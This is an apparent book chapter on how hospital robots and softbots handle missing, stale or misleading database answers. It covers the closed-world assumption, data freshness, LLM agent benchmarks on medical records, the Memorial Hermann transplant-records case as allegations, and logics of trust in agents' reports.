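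KnowRob added reasoning by letting a robot put logical queries to an ontology. Paulius and Sun illustrate the technique with a few rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. One rule makes a room a kitchen if it contains a fridge and a stove, so a robot can find the kitchen even if nobody has labelled it in the database. But if builders have moved the fridge and stove and nobody has updated the entries, the robot can conclude that an empty room is the kitchen. Each rule that draws conclusions from stored facts adds to the errors that a wrong entry can cause. On P's ward, a rule that any accepted kidney is a coming kidney would add to them in the same way.

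openEASE extended such queries to logs of what robots had done. This is valuable after an accident, when an engineer wants to know which version of record 7731 R had read before it gave the injection. The log can answer that only if R saved the record number and version each time it acted.

### How RoboBrain stored its confidence

*RoboBrain* (Saxena, Jain and colleagues, 2014) describes a "knowledge engine" that merged material from research projects with internet sources such as Wikipedia and WordNet, a database of English words. Its designers assumed that some of its contents would be wrong. They stored the material as a graph with 44,347 nodes for concepts and 98,465 edges for the relations between them. A concept could be a word, an image or the parameters of a learned movement, so the graph mixed facts and skills. RoboBrain's nodes did not have to follow predefined templates, as the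 formal statements in openEASE did, which made it easy for other projects to contribute. However, each edge had to be of a recognised type.

New knowledge arrived as a set of edges called a "feed". The system marked each feed with the time, the version of its source, and a pointer back to the original. It then added the feed to the graph and split or merged nodes where needed. For example, when a feed added the fact that a sitting person can use a mug, the system split its existing "cup" node into a cup and a mug, then merged the new mug node with the one from the feed. A wrong merge is a serious error, and it can happen when one word has two meanings, as "plant" can mean a tree or a factory.

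Each node and edge also had a *belief*, a probability that its information was accurate. The belief depended on the trust assigned to the source and on feedback from people, who could approve or disapprove of a concept on a website, edit the graph or physically correct a robot. A query could then sort its results by belief. Saxena and colleagues give no formula for how a disapproval changed the belief, so another designer couldn't reproduce this part from their description.

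They did test one use of it, which was choosing between two algorithms that turned spoken-style commands into steps for a robot. RoboBrain stored a prior belief in the correctness of each algorithm. For each command, it multiplied each algorithm's confidence in its answer by that prior and chose the answer with the higher product. For example, an answer with a confidence of 0.6 from an algorithm with a prior of 0.5 scores 0.30, so it loses to an answer with a confidence of 0.5 from an algorithm with a prior of 0.7, which scores 0.35. On a measure of how closely the steps matched the correct ones word for word, the combination scored 34.2, while the two algorithms alone scored 31.7 and 23.7. On a measure of meaning, the combination scored 24.2, while the algorithms alone scored 16.3 and 27.0. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the combination beats the individual algorithms, but the second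 algorithm did better alone on meaning.

The most durable idea in RoboBrain's design is probably storing the original feeds separately from the conclusions drawn from them. Its designers could rebuild the whole graph from those feeds after a failure or an attack by a malicious source. A hospital that keeps every original entry can likewise rebuild its database after removing a faulty one.

The feedback method works less well for facts that change quickly and that few people can check. Thousands of people can judge whether a bottle of tea belongs in a fridge, but only the people on call can say whether the hospital has accepted a kidney for P, and their answer is out of date by morning.

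### Shared memory for robot teams

Newer systems share information while the robots are working. *RoboOS* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory that every robot in a team can use. It holds a map of floors, rooms and objects, a history of tasks and their results, and the condition of each robot, including its battery level. A central AI model called RoboBrain (unrelated to the 2014 knowledge engine) reads this memory to divide a job among the robots. In tests of planning for several robots, the model scored 81.74%, against 76.21% for DeepSeek-V3, a far larger general model. That result shows little about whether the memory was accurate. Demonstrations with real robots included preparing a burger and fetching an orange and a knife.

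*RoboOS-NeXT* (Tan, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor system, whose memory includes a queue of time-stamped events. Robots can add events to the queue but cannot change or remove them. Applying all the events in order gives the current state of the world. A robot therefore corrects a mistake by adding another event, and the mistake stays visible in the history, as with the two versions of P's record.

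Each robot also sends a "heartbeat", a regular status message that refreshes its profile. The profile lists the robot as idle, busy or offline, so the planner can reassign the robot's work if it drops out. Tan and colleagues tested the system on simple household tasks in a mock setting without physical robots, and compared it with a system that had no memory and could perceive only the current room.

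| Fault | Tasks completed without memory | Tasks completed with RoboOS-NeXT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 89.2% |
| A robot goes offline | 44.5% | 87.6% |
| A tool, such as a gripper, fails | 23.5% | 71.3% |
| The planning model gives instructions that don't fit the surroundings | 31.0% | 78.5% |

The memory helps a team to recover, but none of these faults is a false entry in the memory, and a system with no memory at all is easy to outperform. The paper's restaurant trials are more relevant to P. The system failed 53 times in 200 trials, and Tan and colleagues attribute 16 of those failures (30.2%) to errors in memory operations. Small mistakes in updating and selecting entries accumulated over long tasks. The heartbeat wouldn't catch these mistakes, because it refreshes what the memory holds about the robot, not what that robot once reported about a cup.

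A simulation by Yan and colleagues measured the benefit of sharing only facts. In each of 166 tasks, a robot had to find a named or pictured object in one of four indoor scenes. A newcomer with no memory succeeded in 24.1% of the tasks. Robots that had each explored about half of the space succeeded in 54% to 58%. A newcomer that inherited the memories of two such robots succeeded in 77.1% when the target was described in words and 82.5% when it was shown in a picture. All the robots had the same bodies and software, so the difference came from the stored facts. The study did not test the effect of inheriting a wrong memory.

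Some systems check a remembered fact with a camera. In *HoloAgent-0* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a robot looking for a coffee machine first retrieves likely places from memory, and then a vision model checks whether the machine is in view. If it isn't, the robot looks around and runs the check again. If the search fails, it reports the location so that the system can correct the memory or try another place. *InstAgent* (2026) also uses current observations to verify physical conditions before a robot acts, and it stores the image behind each entry with its time, position and source robot. Camera checks are a good way to catch stale facts about objects, but R's camera can't verify P's kidney offer.

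Merging reports from several robots can introduce errors. *From Raw Data to Shared 3D Semantics* (2026) treats two reports as being about the same object if their labels agree and their positions are close enough, and averages them with more weight on the more confident report. Two identical boxes side by side could therefore be recorded as one. Each object also has a status that can only move forward, from unassigned to claimed, carried and delivered. This stops the status from switching back and forth when messages arrive out of order. But if a robot marks a parcel as delivered by mistake, a later report that correctly says "carried" can't undo it.

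If P's ward used that rule and ranked "withdrawn" above "accepted", a late copy of the acceptance could never overwrite a withdrawal. But if the withdrawal turned out to be a typing mistake, the hospital could not reinstate the offer under the same number. It would need a new offer number, or a person with the authority to override the rule.

### Planned routes in Open-RMF

Hospitals already have a simpler shared database for robot traffic. Open-RMF is open-source software for coordinating fleets from different manufacturers, which could otherwise block each other in corridors and lifts. Each fleet adds its robots' planned routes to a shared schedule. If two routes would bring robots to the same place at the same time, the fleets can change their plans before the robots meet.

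The fleet that publishes a planned route is the best source for it, since nobody else knows where the fleet's robots are due to go. But the route is a prediction, and it becomes false as soon as a robot stops for a trolley in the corridor. The fleet then has to publish the delay. Otherwise, the last published route will show that the robot has moved on when it is still standing by the trolley. Other robots with working sensors should stop before they hit the stopped robot, though they may then block the corridor behind it.

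When a robot stops reporting, it may have broken down, or only its network connection may have failed. A status such as RoboOS-NeXT's "offline" can alert the planner that the robot has stopped reporting, but it doesn't show where the robot is. Until somebody finds the robot, it is safer for other fleets to assume that it could be anywhere between its last confirmed position and the end of its published route.

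## Asking the database and reading the answer

R can draw a false conclusion from a search even when every entry in the database is correct. It may take a missing record for a "no", take an old answer for a current one, or read too much into a status such as "active". When a robot stops reporting, other fleets can't tell from that where it is, and a softbot that finds no record of a patient has a similar problem.

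### When there is no record

At three in the morning, P asks R for a sandwich. Patients shouldn't eat before surgery, because food can come up from the stomach into the lungs under anaesthetic. The hospital therefore allows R to bring food to any patient who has no accepted organ offer. S searches the offers for P's name and finds nothing, so R brings the sandwich. But the coordinator had entered the acceptance at 01:02 under P's hospital number only, and now the operation has to wait.

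The search correctly found no offer under that name. The error was to conclude from this that P had no offer, which is valid only under the *closed-world assumption*, the rule that whatever a database does not contain is false. Reiter set out the rule in 1978 in *On Closed World Data Bases*. It works well for an airline timetable, which lists every flight the airline runs, so a traveller who finds no direct flight between two cities can conclude that there isn't one. Without the rule, a transplant waiting list would also need a row for every person who is not waiting for an organ.

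The assumption can also produce contradictions. Suppose the coordinator records that a kidney will go to either P or patient Q, depending on their crossmatches. The database doesn't imply that either particular patient will get it, so the closed-world assumption makes both statements false, which contradicts the coordinator's entry. Reiter showed that this can't happen in a database that holds only plain facts and rules with a single definite conclusion. An "either P or Q" entry doesn't fit either form, so S should keep it out of any table that it reads under the closed-world assumption.

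Programmers can make this assumption without noticing. Prolog, the language of KnowRob's kitchen rule, treats any statement it can't prove as false. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* describes a planning language with two kinds of negation. The weaker kind means that there is no evidence that P has an offer. The stronger kind, which the sandwich rule needs, means that P is known to have none.

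What S may conclude from an empty search depends on why it was empty.

| How the search came back empty | What S can truthfully answer |
|---|---|
| S searched a complete, current list under the right number | P has no accepted offer |
| S searched under a name that the entry does not contain | Unknown |
| S may read only this hospital's offers | P has no offer through this hospital |
| The server sent the first 20 of 45 offers | Unknown until S has read the rest |
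| S searched a copy made at midnight | P had no offer at midnight |

In all five cases, a carelessly written softbot would send R the same "no". FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a widely used standard for exchanging health records, does better by letting a program attach a reason to an empty list. It has separate codes for a list that is empty because there is nothing to report, because nobody asked, and because somebody is withholding the information. But a code helps only if the person or program that creates the list includes it and S passes it on.

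### Marking where a source is complete

Treating every missing record as "unknown" would be safe, but R would then have to call someone about every hungry patient on the ward. In the 1990s, Etzioni, Golden and Weld developed a compromise for softbots, early internet programs that did errands such as finding a file or a person's e-mail address. A softbot applies the closed-world assumption, that anything not recorded is false, only where it knows its information is complete.

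The softbot keeps a second store alongside its facts, for statements of the form LCW(φ) ("local closed world"). Here φ is a description with blanks in it, such as "file f is in this directory", where f is the blank. LCW(φ) means that the softbot can tell whether φ is true or false however the blanks are filled. When the softbot lists a directory and finds two files, it records two facts and also LCW(file f is in this directory). It can then conclude that a third file is not there, even though the listing contains no statement about that file.

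Applied to the question of whether P has an accepted offer, the method works as follows.

1. If S has stored that P has an offer, or that he has none, it gives that answer.
2. If S has stored neither, but a completeness statement covers the question, it answers "no".
3. Otherwise it answers "unknown" and, if the answer matters, looks for another source.

Suppose S has LCW(patient p has an accepted offer through this hospital). If S finds no offer under P's number, it can answer "no" for this hospital. If the question is about every hospital in the country, it must answer "unknown", because the completeness statement covers only this hospital.

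Completeness statements can be combined to infer others. If S contains everyone on the kidney list and the blood group of every patient in the region, it also contains everyone on the kidney list with blood group O. The reverse does not hold, since a complete list of group O candidates may omit candidates with other blood groups.

The hard part is keeping these statements correct when something changes. If a softbot moves a file of unknown size into a directory, it still knows every file there but not every size, so it has to delete the statement about sizes and keep the one about names. Similarly, if a new patient joins the kidney list before anybody enters her blood group, S still knows who is on the list but can no longer rule out having missed a group O candidate.

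Etzioni, Golden and Weld tested the method in their internet softbot and found a substantial improvement, because the softbot stopped looking for information it already had. *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* cites this line of work and takes a related approach that lets an agent store a general negative statement with exceptions. R could have used such a statement, "Nobody on this ward has an accepted offer except P", to decide both to refuse P's sandwich and to bring one to his neighbour.

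But a completeness statement is itself a report and can be false. If one clinic's nightly upload to the regional list fails and S doesn't detect the failure, S will answer "not listed" for that clinic's patients without marking the answer as less reliable than any other. The statement should depend on evidence that the upload succeeded, such as a row count that matches the clinic's own. It must also include a time, because a list that was complete at midnight can't show whether an offer was accepted at one o'clock.

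### How old an answer can be

A correct entry goes out of date at a rate that a designer can estimate. Suppose a patient's waiting-list status changes once in 30 days on average, and that the changes come at random, so that a change is equally likely in any hour however long ago the last one was. R has a copy of the status that is three days old. To find the chance that the status has not changed since, divide the three days into many short intervals and multiply together the chances of no change in each. As the intervals get shorter, the product approaches e^(−3/30), or e^(−0.1), which is about 90%. In general:

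chance of no change = e^(−age of the copy ÷ average time between changes)

So about one in ten of these three-day-old copies is wrong, even if nobody has made a mistake. The designer can also rearrange the formula to find how old a copy may be. The maximum age is the average time between changes multiplied by −ln(p), where p is the required chance that the copy is still right and ln is the natural logarithm.

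| Required chance that the copy is still right | Greatest age, if the status changes once in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3.2 days |
| 95% | 1.5 days |
| 99% | 7.2 hours |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes |

A nightly copy of the waiting list would therefore fail a 99% requirement for most of the day. An accepted offer changes much faster than a waiting-list status. If acceptances lasted ten hours on average before somebody withdrew or replaced them, R's message from one o'clock would have only a 70% chance of being right at half past four. To meet a 99% requirement, the message could be at most six minutes old.

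These figures assume that a status never changes back and that all patients' statuses change at the same average rate. The first assumption makes little difference. If a status has two values and keeps each for an average of 30 days, the three-day figure rises only from 90.5% to 90.9%, because a copy can become right again after a second change. The second assumption matters more. If half the patients never change status and the other half change once in 15 days on average, the overall average is still one change in 30 days. But a three-day-old copy is certain to be right for the stable half and only 82% likely to be right for the rest, who are probably the sickest patients and the ones R most needs to be right about.

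The assumption of randomness is the weakest of all for P's kidney, because the crossmatch result is due at 04:00. If one crossmatch in ten fails, the message S sent at 01:00 is nearly as reliable at 03:55 as it was when sent, but by 04:05 its chance of being right has dropped to about 90%. A smooth curve misses that drop. If staff know when a fact may change, as they do here, a fixed time such as the "check again by" field in P's record is better than the formula. The formula is more useful for changes that nobody can schedule, such as an infection that makes a patient temporarily unfit for surgery.

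R also has to measure a fact's age from when somebody last confirmed it at its source, because the time of the latest message can make the fact look newer than it is. If R asks S at half past four and S answers from a copy it made at 01:03, the message carries a recent time even though S copied the fact hours earlier. Each further copy adds to the delay.

Instead of asking repeatedly, R could subscribe to changes, so that S sends a message whenever P's offer changes. This shortens the delay, but if R treats "no notice of withdrawal" as "not withdrawn", it is making the closed-world assumption again, this time about messages. That assumption fails if the network is down. S can fix this by regularly sending a completeness statement with a time on it, even when nothing has changed, for example "all changes to offer 58-0316 up to 04:20 sent". If these messages stop, R can tell that its information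 may be incomplete after the time in the last one.

### "Active" patients in Houston

A current entry under the right number can still mislead a reader who reads too much into its label. The liver-transplant programme at Memorial Hermann, a hospital in Houston, is an example and is now the subject of a criminal case.

In the American system, a hospital that puts a patient on the waiting list also enters *donor acceptance criteria*, such as the range of donor ages and weights it would consider for that patient. A patient whose status is "active" will still get no offers if the criteria exclude every donor who becomes available. A program that reads only the status field can't detect this.

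#### What came out in 2024

Memorial Hermann suspended its liver programme in April 2024 and its kidney programme within days. Houston Landing's *Memorial Hermann doctor accused of secretly blocking liver transplants* reported that federal officials were investigating whether a surgeon had secretly altered patient information to make some of his own patients ineligible. Becker's Hospital Review's *Former Memorial Hermann transplant leader charged with falsifying records* reported that the hospital had found a pattern of "irregularities with donor acceptance criteria". ABC13, a Houston television station, reported that the national network showed 38 liver patients on the hospital's list at the time.

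Law&Crime's *Doctor blocked patients from organ transplants by 'manipulating' donor criteria* repeats New York Times reporting from that year that some patients' records allegedly accepted only donors with impossible combinations of age and weight. One patient could supposedly receive a liver only from a toddler weighing 300 pounds. Sanjay Kulkarni, vice chair of the transplant network's ethics committee, told the Times that such patients were technically on the list but "functionally inactive".

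The hospital reopened its transplant programme a year later. In February 2025, the national network declared Memorial Hermann a "member not in good standing", the most severe action it can take. That judgement was about the hospital and does not establish whether the surgeon is guilty.

#### The indictment and the defence

A federal grand jury indicted the surgeon, John Stevenson Bynon Jr., on 14 January 2026 on five counts of making false statements in health care matters. He had directed the hospital's abdominal transplantation and was surgical director for liver transplants. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas (*Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients’ medical records*), patients were active on the liver list, but false statements in their records made them "functionally ineligible" for a donated organ. The office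 alleges that the patients, their families and other members of the medical team did not know, and that many patients stayed ineligible for months. It also alleges that Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, paid for their care as if they could receive organ offers.

The indictment covers changes to five patients' records between March 2023 and March 2024. The Independent's *Houston doctor indicted on charges he falsified records* gives the details. One patient was allegedly ineligible for about 149 days and died in February 2024. Another was allegedly ineligible for about 69 days and died during liver transplant surgery in December 2023. A third, who needed a transplant urgently, also died in December 2023, two days after Bynon allegedly entered false criteria. The other two received livers at other hospitals. The charges concern false statements, so a conviction would not by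 itself establish that the entries caused the deaths. Neither the indictment nor the prosecutors' announcement gives a motive.

Bynon has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer, Samy Khalil, said after the first hearing that everything Bynon did was lawful and in good faith. ABC13's *Former surgeon accused of altering patient records* (2026) describes Bynon's motion to dismiss the case, in which he acknowledges changing the acceptance criteria for the five patients. He contends that they were too ill for a transplant and that he kept them on the active list until their health improved. He also argues that the changes were consistent with guidance UNOS issued during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to federal inspection documents from the earlier inquiry, cited by Becker's Hospital Review, he admitted to "shortcuts" meant to ensure that patients "were safely transplanted".

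The prosecutors replied that these arguments are for a jury to consider and are no reason to dismiss the case. According to an unsigned summary by Puresource News, the judge called the case unusual and didn't rule on the motion at the hearing, which left the trial set for 22 June 2026. None of these accounts reports a trial or a verdict, so the indictment's claims should be read as allegations.

#### Why a softbot would have misread the list

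The two sides dispute whether the entries were false and whether making them was a crime, but they largely agree that Bynon changed the criteria and that the patients stayed active. Prosecutors say the "active" status concealed that these patients couldn't get offers, while the defence says their surgeon thought they should not have a transplant yet. On either account, a softbot that took "active" to mean "could be offered a liver tonight" would have been wrong.

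Reading the database more often wouldn't have helped. A softbot that checked the status every night for 149 days could have found "active" every time, and the completeness and age checks described so far wouldn't have detected a problem. A second reader of the same field would have found the same value.

The remedy is to ask about the condition that the action depends on. If R has to know whether P might be called to surgery tonight, S should combine P's status with his acceptance criteria and anything else that can block an offer. The query "Is P active?" covers only his status. S can test the criteria by counting how many of last year's donors they would have allowed. If none of 300 qualify, S should report "active, but no recent donor meets the criteria" and leave it to a clinician to say whether the criteria are a mistake or a deliberate choice, since P might have a good medical reason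 for such strict criteria.

A designer can find many of these gaps before R starts work by writing down what each value in the fields R uses means to the people who enter it. A coordinator might have explained that "active" means the patient is on the list and the hospital has not marked him as temporarily unsuitable. Measurements need definitions too, because a laboratory's formula can include something that the measurement's name doesn't show, as with kidney scores that once included an adjustment for race.

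### Letting an LLM agent write the queries

If the designers know in advance what R will ask, they can write fixed queries for S and check each one for these mistakes. They can't do this for every question a nurse might ask S in her own words, so a hospital may want to make S an LLM agent that writes its own searches and interprets the results. Several groups have tested agents on this work.

#### MedAgentBench

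*MedAgentBench* (2025) was, as far as its creators knew, the first test in which agents had to work on their own in a medical-records system. Clinicians wrote its 300 tasks, which fall into ten categories. The simulated system holds 100 patient profiles with more than 700,000 records. The profiles come from de-identified records at Stanford and include laboratory tests, vital signs, diagnoses and orders for procedures and drugs. The agent works through FHIR, sending a GET request to read a record and a POST request to create one, such as an order for potassium. It has eight rounds to finish each task.

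Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the twelve models, completing 69.67% of the tasks. It completed about 85% of the tasks that only involved finding information, but 54% of those that involved changing the record. The test's creators concluded that the models showed great potential but were not yet ready to be highly reliable agents. All twelve models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current model would do.

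The models' most common mistakes were sending requests in the wrong format and answering in a full sentence when the task called for a number. Ordinary software can catch both. A correctly formatted order for the wrong dose is more dangerous, because the system will accept it.

Some of the tasks directly test how an agent handles missing or old results. In one, the agent must report a patient's latest magnesium level from the past 24 hours, or −1 if there is none. In another, it must find the last result of a blood-sugar test and order a new test if that result is more than a year old. These are good rules for S to follow, but the tasks state them, so passing shows only that an agent can apply a time limit it was given. It doesn't show whether the agent would have checked the result's age without being told, and P's safety would depend on that if nobody had thought to write the limit down.

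#### Better tools and harder tasks

Part of the difficulty was in the software around the model. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, includes a second version of MedAgentBench with a clearer prompt and built-in tools for arithmetic and formatting. It also has a memory that adds an instruction after each failure to help the agent avoid repeating the mistake. The arithmetic and formatting tools are worth copying, since a model should not do unit conversions or dose calculations unaided.

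Scores with the memory switched on need more caution. The 300 tasks follow ten templates, so each template has on average 30 versions that differ mainly in the patient and the values. A lesson from one failure can therefore help with the other 29. A high score would show that an agent can learn a hospital's routine requests, but it would be much weaker evidence that S can handle a request that is new to it.

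*PhysicianBench* (2026) is closer to real clinical work. Its tasks come from actual consultations, and a separate panel of physicians validated them. The agent has to find the relevant information, reason about it, carry out actions such as orders and referrals, and document what it did. The test then checks the records, so an agent gets no credit for claiming to have placed an order that isn't there. S should likewise read back each entry after writing it on P's ward.

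Long tasks give errors more chances to accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes eight steps correctly only 66% of the time. A designer who knows only a model's accuracy on single questions will therefore overestimate how well it handles a whole consultation. R's question about P's offer needs only a few steps, so a hospital that keeps S's job that short can expect a better result than these long tests suggest. Calculating how far R should believe S's answer requires S's error rate on that particular question.

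#### When the record cannot answer

*FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) tests agents on reading records but not on writing them. It pairs questions from clinicians with de-identified records from MIMIC-IV, a large collection of American hospital data. Agents have to search thousands of records, reason about the order of events and handle case-sensitive terms. Some questions have no relevant results.

A search that misses a record gives the same empty result as a search for a record that doesn't exist. If a patient's record has "Tacrolimus" with a capital letter and the agent runs a case-sensitive search for "tacrolimus", it finds nothing, just as it would for a patient who has never had the drug. An agent that has learned to answer "none" whenever a search is empty will be right about the patient who never had the drug but wrong about the one who did. A high score on questions whose correct answer is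 "none" is therefore reassuring only if the agent also does well on questions whose answers are hard to find.

S should also distinguish a question whose answer is "none" from one that the record can't answer. The answer to "Which immunosuppressants did P receive last week?" may be "none", but no table contains the answer to "Will P's body reject the kidney?", so S should decline to give one. For this reason, EHRSQL, the collection from which FHIR-AgentBench takes its questions, includes some unanswerable questions. In a 2024 competition based on EHRSQL, Lee, Kweon and colleagues gave a point for each correct answer and each correct refusal, nothing for refusing a question that had an answer, and a penalty for each wrong answer.

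The size of the penalty for a wrong answer can reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents get the same 100 questions, all of which have answers. The first answers every question and gets 90 right. The second answers 70 correctly and declines the other 30. If the score is the number of right answers, the first agent ranks higher. If each wrong answer also loses ten points, the first scores 90 − 100 = −10 and the second scores 70. The second agent is the better choice for P's injection, where a wrong answer is much worse than a telephone call. The hospital might reasonably prefer the first for finding a spare wheelchair.

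Evidence from 2026 suggests that agents don't reliably refrain from acting when they lack information. The agents that Lin and colleagues tested often acted without the decisive record, and the newest models in Zhao and colleagues' reservation test held back only when the search result showed the second booking. An empty list without a reason, or a status without a time, can likewise hide that information is missing.

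The model can still translate a nurse's question into a search, but ordinary software should run the search by hospital number, fetch all the pages of results, and attach the time and any completeness statement before passing the results to the model. The same software can withhold a "no" from R unless a completeness statement covers the question. When P asked for his sandwich, R would then have received "unknown: searched by name only" and could have asked the night nurse before going to the kitchen.

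## Deciding how far to believe one agent's report

S can be wrong even when it searches a complete, current table under the right number, and R receives only S's answer. Before R acts on the message that the hospital has accepted a kidney for P, it needs to estimate how likely the message is to be true. That depends on what S vouches for when it sends such a message and on how often S is right.

### What an "inform" message means

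The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, defined 22 kinds of message for software agents, among them requests, proposals and refusals. According to FIPA (2002), an agent that sends an "inform" message believes the statement in it and intends the receiver to believe it too. The sender must also not already believe that the receiver has a view on the matter. If *a* is the statement "the hospital has accepted a kidney for P", the conditions on S's beliefs are:

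believes(S, a) and not believes(S, R has a view on a)

A "view" here can be a firm belief or only a leaning. FIPA has separate messages for receivers that already have a view. "Confirm" is for a receiver that is unsure of something true, and "disconfirm" is for a receiver that believes, or leans towards, something false. When the crossmatch fails at four, S should send R a disconfirm message, because R still has the acceptance from one o'clock. Under the rule, S also can't repeat the one o'clock message as a reminder. But S could inform R that the acceptance still stood at 03:50, which is new and more useful.

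From an inform message, R can conclude that S believes the hospital has accepted and wants R to believe it too. Whether R should believe it depends, in FIPA's words, on R's "trust in the sincerity and reliability of the sender". Leturc and Bonnet's *A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity* treats these as separate kinds of trust. A database program that faithfully copies a wrong entry is sincere but unreliable. Insincerity is a practical worry if an attacker has taken over S. FIPA's standard doesn't cover agents with a reason to be insincere, such as one protecting confidential information.

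### Checking whether the sender follows the rule

A hospital that buys S from a supplier will want to check that S sends "inform" only when it believes the statement. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, treated this as ordinary program verification, which means showing that the program meets a specification, in this case the rule. He found that nobody could do this for FIPA's rule, because nobody knew how to attribute beliefs of FIPA's kind to a program. S might have "accepted" in its main table and "withdrawn" in a message it has received but not yet processed. Even an engineer who read all of S's code couldn't say which of the two S believes.

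In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh makes the same practical objection and adds a philosophical one, that communication is public while beliefs are private. In an auction, a raised hand counts as a bid whether or not the person meant to bid. Singh thinks messages between agents should work the same way, so that their meaning doesn't depend on what happens inside the sender.

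Wooldridge's solution was to replace belief with knowledge in Moses's technical sense, which an engineer can work out from a program's states. But an agent can't know something false, so S could inform R of an acceptance only if no late or mistaken entry was possible. On a real ward, S could inform R only that the table read "accepted" at 01:03. That is a good rule for S, but R must still decide whether the table was right. To apply the test, somebody must also inspect S's program, which the supplier may refuse to show. Wooldridge (2000), in *Semantic Issues in the Verification of Agent Communication Languages*, returned to the problem of finding rules that let an independent observer check whether agents follow them.

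Singh's own proposal needs no access to the program. When S informs R of something, S takes on *commitments*, which are public obligations from one agent to another within a group that can hold the agents to account. Singh bases these commitments on three claims that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas found in every act of communication.

| Claim | What S commits to | How the hospital could check |
|---|---|---|
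| The message is true | The hospital has accepted a kidney for P | Ask the surgeon |
| The sender is sincere | S believes that it has | Look for contradictory messages from S at about the same time |
| The sender is justified | S has reason to know | Inspect the entry that S read, and its time |

S owes the first two commitments to R and the third to the whole group, here the hospital's network of robots and softbots. Singh acknowledges that agents in an open system can't safely determine whether another agent is sincere. The other two commitments are easier to check and matter more to P.

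A commitment makes S answerable for a false report, but it doesn't make the report true. If R injects P at half past four and the hospital finds at nine that S broke its commitment, P has already had the drug. Singh allows for broken commitments by adding further commitments about what must happen next. A softbot can't compensate anyone, so a person or company has to take responsibility for it. This improves S's reports only if that person or company loses something when S is wrong and responds by making S more accurate.

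### From being told to believing

Churn-Jung Liau set out the step from being told something to believing it in a 2003 logic of belief, information and trust. Dastani, Herzig and colleagues (2005), in *Inferring Trust*, restate its axioms. The central one has this form for R and S:

if believes(R, informed(R, S, a)) and trusts(R, S, a), then believes(R, a)

Here trusts(R, S, a) means that R trusts S's judgement on whether *a* is true. On P's ward, R can reason as follows.

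1. R believes that S has informed it that the hospital has accepted a kidney for P.
2. R trusts S's judgement on whether the hospital has accepted a kidney for P.
3. R therefore believes that the hospital has accepted a kidney for P.

Without line 2, R can conclude only that S sent the message. The trust in line 2 also applies to only one statement. R might trust S about which offers the hospital has accepted, because S reads the table that records them, but not about crossmatch results, which S gets second-hand. If S then sends "accepted, and the crossmatch has passed", R can believe the first half without believing the second.

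The axiom also implies that if R knows S has told it something and R doesn't believe it, then R doesn't trust S on that statement. Suppose the surgeon tells R directly that she has withdrawn, and S then reports that she has accepted. R can't keep believing the surgeon and also trust S on this point.

Liau offers some optional axioms that a designer should be cautious about adopting. Under "symmetric trust", an agent that trusts a source on a statement also trusts it on the opposite statement. That would be a mistake for S, whose "no" may be much more reliable than its "yes". Under "transferability", if R believes that S trusts the laboratory's softbot on some statement, R must trust that softbot on it too. The axiom doesn't require R to trust S, so one careless softbot could spread its trust to every robot that knew of that trust.

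Line 2 either holds or doesn't, so it can't represent the case where S is trustworthy about only part of what a word conveys. *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision* (Booth and Hunter, 2017) assesses trust before any change of belief. It groups together the situations that a source can't reliably tell apart, and the receiver weakens each report to include every situation the source might have confused with the one it reported. For example, R might trust S to distinguish a refusal from every other response, but not a provisional yes from an acceptance. When S reports "accepted", R would record "accepted or provisional yes", which is too weak to support an injection but enough to justify a telephone call. The paper also shows that an agent can sometimes gain by sending misleading reports to a receiver that uses this method.

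### Whether trust needs evidence

Liau's logic derives beliefs from trust but barely covers where that trust should come from. Philosophers have long disagreed about this in their work on *testimony*, which means anything one person learns from another's word.

David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that our confidence in witnesses comes only from having observed that reports usually match the facts. On this view, a hearer needs evidence of reliability that doesn't depend on the speaker's word. Thomas Reid held in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. Tyler Burge gave the modern version of Reid's view in *Content Preservation* (1993), arguing that a hearer may accept what a speaker presents as true as long as it is intelligible and there is no stronger reason to doubt it.

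C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony* (1992) gives the main argument against Hume, that nobody has checked enough to meet his standard. Most people have never verified their own date of birth, and much of what they count as experience of how the world works came from other people. Elizabeth Fricker replied in *Against Gullibility* (1994) that a hearer must assess the particular speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence, but need not verify testimony in general. She argued that a rule excusing the hearer from this assessment would permit gullibility.

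On Burge's view, R would accept S's message at one in the morning unless something counted against it, such as an expired "check again by" field or a contrary message from the surgeon. On Hume's or Fricker's view, R would need evidence about S before it believed the message, even if nothing looked wrong. In *Revealed Epistemic Trust*, Li, van der Torre and Yu (2026) formally model two similar policies. In the "white-list" model, an agent accepts what trusted information in a report supports. In the "black-list" model, it accepts what is left after avoiding distrusted patterns. They infer an agent's trust from which reports it accepts and rejects, so a hospital could use R's logs to find out which policy R follows.

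The black-list policy lets R use a new source immediately, which helps on a busy ward, whereas a white-list policy would make it ignore a new laboratory softbot until somebody had checked its reports. But the black-list policy also exposes R to every fault that nobody has yet put on the list. Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008) gives a similar example. A man finds what looks like a diary in English, dropped by an alien. He has no reason to distrust it, but he also has no idea whether aliens write diaries to record events, to tell stories or to deceive. Lackey thinks he isn't justified in believing it. R is in much the same position with an unfamiliar softbot, since experience with honest people is no guide to how a new program fails.

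Coady's point about checking is also weaker for a robot. A child has to believe its parents before it can assess them, but a hospital can compare 500 of S's answers with the surgeons' decisions before R works a shift. This audit still depends on testimony, because the surgeons have to say what they decided, but the hospital can choose to trust the people who made the decisions rather than the program that reports them. R should therefore require evidence of S's reliability for the injection, though accepting S's report by default is tolerable for fetching the drug.

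### The chance that a "yes" is right

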